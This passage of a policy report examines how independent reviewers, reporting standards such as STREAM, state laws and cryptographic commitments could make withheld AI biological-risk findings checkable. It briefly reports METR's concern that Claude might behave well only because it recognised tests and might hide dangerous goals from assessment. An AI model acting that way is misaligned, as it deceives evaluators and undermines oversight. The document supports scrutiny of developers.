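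METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections to the reasoning. Claude might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. METR was also uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that Claude was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from such an assessment. It said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

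Anthropic then changed the report. A summary by METR (2026) links to separate reviews of the February and March versions, so readers can compare them. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in its February Risk Report. That review also has an original and an updated version, each with an appendix on the differences.

These reviews show that a developer can let an outsider read confidential material and publish a disagreement without revealing the material. Redactions might matter more in a biological report. Most of the redacted passages in the sabotage report were commercial, but a biological report might have to omit the answers its conclusion depends on.

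### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has the biological expertise that a reader of the 2023 transcripts would have needed. Its published rules for this kind of work, *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, expand on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

SecureBio tests models itself. It asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what someone would get by defeating the safeguards. In its public reports, SecureBio lists the versions it received and says so if its access was inadequate.

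Companies cover SecureBio's costs for some assessments, and for others it accepts no money. It discloses which arrangement applied and never lets payment depend on the results. It also controls its methods and the wording of its public reports.

Under SecureBio's rules, a developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological details according to a list called the BioTIER refusal set, or after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments, and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. In 2023 Anthropic and its contractor decided which of their own findings were too dangerous to publish. SecureBio's rules give that decision to the evaluator, which has less reason than a developer to hide an embarrassing score.

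SecureBio also tries to stop developers from training their models to pass its tests. It keeps some questions to itself and checks whether models do worse on them than on those it has used with companies. Developers receive only overall scores, so they can't tell which answers to correct.

SecureBio has published independent reports on pre-release assessments, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it publishes only when it considers disclosure appropriate. If it tests a model and doesn't publish a report, outsiders can't tell whether the results were too dangerous to release, too uninteresting to report, or awkward for the developer.

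### The biological chapters

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had separate chapters on known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In an August report, the company had to correct part of that assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers.

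Anthropic used another of its models to search the contractors' messages, and that model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been put to either harmless or harmful use. An outside virologist could probably have read the same 92 transcripts in a few days and judged whether the staff were right.

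In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since raised its rating for that period to low. An outsider could not have found the mistake by reading the full February report, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms. Finding it would have required access to the company's systems, or at least a reviewer who thought to ask which users the filters did not cover.

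Both The Next Web and thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. The biological chapter would have been a good choice for such a review. Anthropic had recently changed its novel-weapons threshold, replacing AI that could "significantly help" attackers with AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report said that Anthropic's models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The public can't check that judgment because it depends on how experts interpreted model answers that the public can't read.

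Anthropic asked Claude to review part of the report. It gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, far more than METR received. The review, which Anthropic published, acknowledged the conflict of interest and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the company's rating for a different risk, that of models acting against human intentions. It criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident when a more general description would have been safe to publish. A human reviewer would rarely get such broad access, but a company's own product can't provide the independence the public needs.

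The next dispute concerned Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists an attacker would need to design and use a novel weapon. Critics who examined the public evidence in September 2026 thought this was probably right, but they worried about how few people had supplied it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

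The critics also questioned a test in which the model had to analyse and design genetic sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, which would have cost between $300 and $750 at the wages the critics quoted. The model could process up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, which they priced at $50. The comparison is rough, since the model also had two hours to use software tools and a powerful chip. Still, a larger budget might have raised its score, and someone with access to the model could find out by running the test again.

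Anthropic had given outside groups a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other risks, such as models acting on their own, but the critics found no disclosed independent assessment of its chemical and biological abilities, or of the private evidence about them. They wanted at least one outside assessor to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. As an example, they cited a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, so Anthropic's biological claims had received outside scrutiny in at least one other case.

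Anthropic's report that month on scientists who had used Claude for sensitive research did have an outside reader. The New York Times reported that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, reviewed it before its release and found its examples "chilling". The newspaper did not say whether he saw the scientists' conversations with Claude or only Anthropic's account of them, so it is hard to know how much weight his judgment deserves.

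The table compares the candidates.

| Reader | Access to the evidence | Independence | Expertise | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | What the company offers, unless a committee issues a subpoena | High, though they have political interests | Usually low in biology | Very high |
| Government scientists | Models, mostly by voluntary agreement | High, though governments set their budgets and priorities | High where specialist staff remain | Limited if the results are classified |
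| Cleared outside experts | Government secrets relevant to their work, but company findings only by consent | Varies | Can be very high | Low for classified findings |
| SecureBio | Models, by agreement with the developer | Fairly high, though some developers pay its costs | High in biology | High, except for hazardous or confidential details |
| Reviewers under Anthropic's policy | Almost all of a Risk Report and some follow-up answers | Fairly high, though Anthropic selects them | Depends on whom it selects | High in a public review, except for confidential details |

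### A small pool of experts

Few people understand both dangerous viruses and AI testing, and many of them have worked with the developers. SecureBio designed a virology test that Anthropic uses to measure Claude's progress. Esvelt, who prepared the box of test tubes, co-founded SecureBio and has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Relman, who served on the bird flu board, later tested a chatbot for a company he couldn't name. People who have worked together on the same problem for years may share assumptions about what stops attackers, though this doesn't make their judgments wrong.

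One remedy is to use separate reviewers for the two kinds of knowledge. A virologist with no connection to AI companies could assess the answers while a testing specialist examined how the developer had obtained them. Anthropic's policy already allows the company to divide a report among reviewers with different expertise. A virologist who has never worked on AI might also be quicker to notice that an impressive answer is standard textbook material.

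### Reviewers who need to be invited back

A reviewer who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic gave it access again after it had published serious objections. But this is one reviewer and one unusually open company, and there are no reviews to examine from developers that refuse outside review. We can't infer from METR's experience how most companies would react to criticism.

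The risk would be smaller if someone other than the company chose the reviewer. The Trust's right to approve Anthropic's choice gives it some control, but less than it would have if it picked the reviewer itself. The bird flu researchers did not choose the members of the board that judged their papers, although Osterholm complained that NIH had chosen the witnesses badly.

### Disagreement that stays private

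Favourable reviews are weaker evidence if a company can keep unfavourable ones private. In the earlier example, a favourable review from an expert who had read the data raised an official's estimate of the danger from 18 to 64 per cent.

Now suppose the company privately consults three such experts, who work independently, and publishes a review only if it is favourable. If each expert has an 80 per cent chance of endorsing a true warning and a 10 per cent chance of endorsing a false one, as before, the company has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one endorsement if the warning is true and a 27 per cent chance if it is false. An official who knew this should raise the estimate only to about 45 per cent, but one who didn't know about the other two experts would still put it at 64 per cent.

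The company could prevent this by announcing each review before it begins and committing to publish at least the reviewer's overall verdict. Classified reviews could follow the same rule. The bird flu board published its 12 to 6 vote and the reasons on both sides without releasing the disputed details of the experiments. In 2023, senators would have learned more from even an unexplained count of dissenters than from Amodei's remark that everyone who had received a briefing was disquieted.

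### A verdict without reasons

People who distrust Anthropic may also distrust a reviewer who tells them only that Anthropic is right. They have a point, because the reviewer has replaced one unexplained judgment with another. But reviewers can safely publish most of their reasons.

Outsiders can check reasoning when it is published, as Anthropic's August report shows. According to thezvi, the report estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that any given well-resourced group would try to make a novel biological weapon, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed. If an attempt succeeded, the chance that someone would use or accidentally release the weapon was 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives a risk of 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's high estimate of the total risk was 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

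Thezvi thought the 5 to 20 per cent figure was far too low, especially for accidents, and could argue this without seeing anything secret. Outsiders can't argue in the same way about how Claude's answers affect these figures. A reviewer is most useful for that part of the argument and can keep the public explanation short.

Such a reviewer might have written of the 2023 tests, "I read all the answers. The models were right about a third of the time, and I would have marked six questions differently. I found most of the correct answers online within an hour. My disagreement with Anthropic does not depend on anything I have left out." These findings are invented, but a real reviewer could have published a similar statement without naming a pathogen or describing any laboratory step.

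## Which reporting rules and test designs make withheld findings checkable?

A company can keep hazardous details private and still let outsiders check much of what it reports by describing what it withheld, having someone independent confirm it, and preserving the evidence so that nobody can alter it later. STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers the first two steps well, but it is voluntary. California and New York require developers to explain their redactions but give nobody a right to read the full version. No current rule would require a company to show its evidence at a private briefing like those of 2023.

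### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting an AI model's results on chemistry or biology test questions. The criteria apply to model reports, which developers publish when they release a new model. The group included staff from SecureBio and METR and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

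Under the standard, a developer states what kind of attacker the test concerns, how many questions it contains, who wrote the marking scheme and how often the markers agreed. The developer also identifies the model version and the safeguards that were running. It gives the scores with a margin of error and either compares them with human scores or explains why it can't.

Five criteria concern the developer's conclusions. The developer should state what result would have changed its conclusions and whether it decided this before the test. It should also predict how models will perform in the near future, report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements among the staff. An official briefed in 2023 would have wanted much the same information.

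A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. For example, it gets half a point for stating whether the markers largely agreed, and a full point for giving a statistic. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can score full marks if the report lets readers see its flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues tried not to require developers to disclose anything hazardous. They ask for at least one sample question and answer, but the developer can black out most of both as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. In their invented example, notes give the kind and approximate length of the missing passages, and a comment places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can see from this that the test requires long procedures and not just facts, without learning anything an attacker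 could use.

Developers can also leave out an item completely without losing points. To do so, they must confirm in the report that they gave that specific item to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must make a statement about it. If the party confirms only that it received a file, readers learn almost nothing about the evidence.

STREAM does not cover red-teaming or studies of uplift, which need their own rules. But Gryphon's 2023 work was close to the kind of test it does cover, because the firm asked the models a fixed set of questions many times and marked the answers. The public statements would have earned some credit for describing the stages of an attack and making predictions, but none for the model version, the markers or the scores. Casagrande's December statement could not have filled the gaps in Anthropic's July post, because STREAM requires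 all the information to be in one document. The standard would not have covered whatever officials heard in private.

### How three companies scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. They chose companies that were already among the most open about this kind of testing, so other companies would probably have done worse.

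OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another, a set of long-form questions from Gryphon and OpenAI. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another, because 16 of the 23 applicable criteria were at least partly met by one company or another. No company met the other seven. None printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

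Some of the gaps could have misled a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which each question has a single correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not trying to hide anything. Still, OpenAI could have safely included a sentence about the easier format to warn readers.

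The comparison has limits. Reed and colleagues accepted that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores, and only one of them made the first assessment of Google DeepMind's report. The companies also published their reports before the standard existed, so they could not have tried to meet it. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed.

Developers might reasonably object to the work involved, as safety teams often write these reports against a commercial deadline and may have half a dozen tests to describe. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. That answers the objection where the company already has the information, but less so for a comparison with human experts, which can be expensive, though the standard accepts an explanation instead. Most of the gaps in 2023 would have taken little work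 to fill. Anthropic could have named the model versions and described the markers in a short paragraph.

### Redaction under California law

California turned some of this into law in September 2025 with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53). The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

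The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion closely resembles 1a3orn's principle of substitution.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the law where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted material for five years.

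A company can use a "public safety" exemption to hide weak evidence as well as dangerous information. Suppose a company tests its model on eight people and gets an ambiguous result. It might redact the number of participants and say this protects "sensitive details of a biological evaluation". The number could not help an attacker, and study design is normally public under the developers' own reporting tiers, but readers would not know that the redacted detail was the number of participants. SB 53 does not assign anyone to read the redacted passage. The attorney general could go to court, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction.

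A stricter rule could make companies say whether they had removed a score, a method or a model's answer, and could require an outsider to confirm the reason, as STREAM does. The legislative record for the State of California's *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have moved in this direction by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, who would have sent the attorney general a summary of each audit. Legislators dropped the requirement. The auditors would have checked whether a company was following its own safety protocol, not whether its biological findings were right, but they would have had a reason to ask for the full documents.

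### False statements in private

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. The ban applies to private meetings too, because it is not limited to published documents. Its wording covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

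The law would not have covered the 2023 briefings even if it had been in force. No model from that year is known to have passed the computing threshold, and Anthropic's revenue was far below $500 million. If a large developer gave the same briefing today, the ban would apply to its statements about its own models, but the rules on redaction and retention would not apply, because a briefing is not a document published to comply with the law. The ban would not cover a contractor in Gryphon's position, since it does not train models.

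A forecast as vague as Amodei's would be hard to challenge, and his was about AI models in general, not only Claude. The ban is better suited to a claim that someone could compare with the scores, such as "the model answered almost every question correctly".

### Who gets the full version in New York and Europe?

New York has copied most of California's approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same grounds for redaction, five-year retention period and ban on false statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

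In both states, large developers have to send a government office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Neither law requires them to send unredacted versions of what they publish. But New York's new office can write rules that add reporting requirements, so it might be able to demand more without new legislation.

Regulators receive more information in the European Union. The EU's code of practice has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) for developers of general-purpose models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the underlying law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code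 of Practice* (2025), the European Commission would be able to enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them.

A European official who doubts a company's biological claims can ask to test the model, which is better than reading a redacted summary of the company's tests. The public gains much less unless the official reports what the tests found.

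| Rule | Who gets more than the public? | Would it cover a private briefing to US officials? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | An independent party, if the developer wants credit for withheld items | No |
| California's SB 53 | A state office, but only summaries of risks from internal use | Only through the ban on false or misleading statements |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office, which gets similar summaries and can add requirements | The same as in California, from January 2027 |
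| EU code of practice | The AI Office | No |

CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, to the authorities within seven days. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Companies would no longer choose whether to brief the government about such a finding, but the value of the briefing would still depend on whether they had to hand over the questions, answers and scores from their tests.

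### Harmless stand-in tasks

Researchers can avoid much of the secrecy by testing a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues used tasks that together resembled building a virus. With a harmless task, researchers can publish the instructions, results and marking scheme, so anyone with a laboratory can repeat the work.

A trial like this can show that a model helps people with the stand-in task, but the result may not transfer to a real threat. Students may be able to learn a common laboratory procedure from manuals and videos without a chatbot's help, while a chatbot might help them a lot with a procedure that few people have written about. In that case the trial would understate the model's effect. It could also overstate the effect, because a model may know the common procedure well from the many descriptions of it and perform badly on the rare one.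 Harmless tasks also cannot show whether a developer's filters work, since the filters should not block harmless questions.

A stand-in test is most informative when it is easier than the real task and the model still does badly. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60 per cent. Answering the questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks an expert's ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and a reason for more tests.

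An outside evaluator could test whether harmless questions can substitute for hazardous ones by writing 50 of each, all of the same kind, giving them to a dozen models, and publishing only the scores. Officials could use the harmless set to judge later models only if scores on the two sets rose and fell together. This would work only for knowledge, because checking a substitute for a test of laboratory skills would require letting novices attempt the dangerous task.

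### Questions that an outsider keeps

Some test questions have to stay secret because they are hazardous or because later models might learn the answers. When the developer and its contractor keep the questions, as in 2023, outsiders have to trust the score they report. An independent evaluator who writes and keeps the questions can test several companies' models on the same set and publish scores that readers can compare. SecureBio already withholds some of its questions from developers.

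Such a score can show that a model answers difficult questions its developer has not trained it on, but not that the answers would help anyone. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's choice of questions and marking. To test a company's model, the evaluator also usually has to send the questions to the company's computers, where staff could record them. A contract can forbid this, but it is safer to replace the questions regularly as well.

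Private test sets can be small. Reed and colleagues describe a set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report, and they could not tell from the report whether it tested recall, reasoning or planning. If a model scores 50 per cent on a set that size, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33), or about 17 percentage points. This treats the questions as a random sample of those the evaluator might have asked. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent between one model and the next could easily be luck. The evaluator can safely publish the number of questions and one redacted example, and readers need both to interpret the score.

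### Sealing a result for later

A cryptographic commitment lets a company withhold a result for years and later show that it hasn't changed it. The company writes the result, m, in a file and adds a long random number, r. It then runs both through a hash function, H, which is standard software that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes only that string, c = H(r, m). When the company later releases m and r, anyone can run the same function and check whether the string matches.

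Changing even one digit of the file produces a completely different string. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file that matches a string from a modern hash function such as SHA-256, or to work backwards from the string to the file. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew the file contained only a whole-number percentage could try all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

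Suppose Amodei had put such a string in the hearing record on 25 July 2023. In the sealed file, Anthropic might have recorded that its best model got 38 per cent of Gryphon's questions right, and that the company estimated a 60 per cent chance that an unguarded model would get 90 per cent right by July 2026. (The score and the forecast are invented.) An attacker would have learned nothing from the string. Three years later, Anthropic could have opened the file while an independent expert put the same questions to a current model. Senators could then have compared a dated, numerical forecast with what happened, which nobody can do with the phrase "a substantial risk".

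Opening the file would prove that Anthropic had written those figures by that date, but not that the 38 per cent was honest or that Gryphon had asked sensible questions. A company could also cheat by sealing several forecasts and opening only the best one. If it had sealed predictions of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, one would be bound to look fairly good. Officials should therefore accept only one string for each claim and agree in advance on the date for opening it, so that everyone will know if the company refuses. Someone trustworthy should also hold a copy of the file in case the company loses it.

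Commitments can also protect evidence that should never become public. The company could make a separate string for each transcript, list the strings, and publish a single string for the whole list. Years later, a cleared reviewer could confirm that nobody had edited the transcripts or removed any from the list, but could not tell whether the company had left some off at the start. This would still improve on SB 53, which requires a company to keep its unredacted text for five years but gives outsiders no way to check whether the text it kept is the original.

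A company could seal its definition of danger in the same way. If Anthropic and its experts had sealed their unpublished 2023 standard before testing, a reviewer could now read it and confirm that they had not changed it to fit the results.

### Leaks to the press

Sometimes the public learns about withheld findings only because employees talk to journalists. On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed answers. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies. Unnamed people told the newspaper that experts in biology and terrorism had reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

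OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons, that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it refers credible, real-world dangers to law enforcement.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also recounts the newspaper's finding that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn.

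Readers can check very little of this. They don't know who the experts were, whether they agreed with each other, whether the same answers were easy to find online, or how many of the exchanges, beyond "some", the experts considered accurate. Pearl suspected that reliable books remained more dangerous than AI models, but had not seen the exchanges either. Much like the 2023 warnings, the leak gave the public alarming expert opinions about transcripts that nobody else could read.

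The story also lost some qualifications as other outlets repeated it. CybersecAsia wrote that hundreds of users had asked for instructions and that ChatGPT had provided "detailed, workable answers", which sounds as if every user got such an answer. It did not mention OpenAI's statement that most of the requests were about poisons.

The change in GPT-5's rating is the most useful part of the leak for an official, because OpenAI could explain it without describing any exchanges. SB 53 would not have revealed the change. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but the law does not expressly require them to announce later changes to those assessments. Dangerous answers to users are not reportable safety incidents either, unless serious harm follows.

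A newspaper can make withheld findings easier to check by obtaining the transcripts and showing them to named specialists, as The New York Times did in April 2026. But people who give transcripts to journalists tend to choose the alarming ones, and the newspaper can't count the thousands of routine refusals it never receives.

### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 now gives some employees a safer way to report dangers than going to the press. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Reports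 to the state are exempt from public records requests, so employees can include hazardous details without making them public.

These provisions don't cover disclosures to newspapers. They also apply only to employees, so they probably wouldn't protect an outside expert, such as Relman, who is bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Reports from employees could matter most for private briefings. The attorney general will rarely know what a company told officials in private, or whether its unpublished scores supported those claims. An employee who knows both could report a misleading briefing as a violation and hand over the scores.
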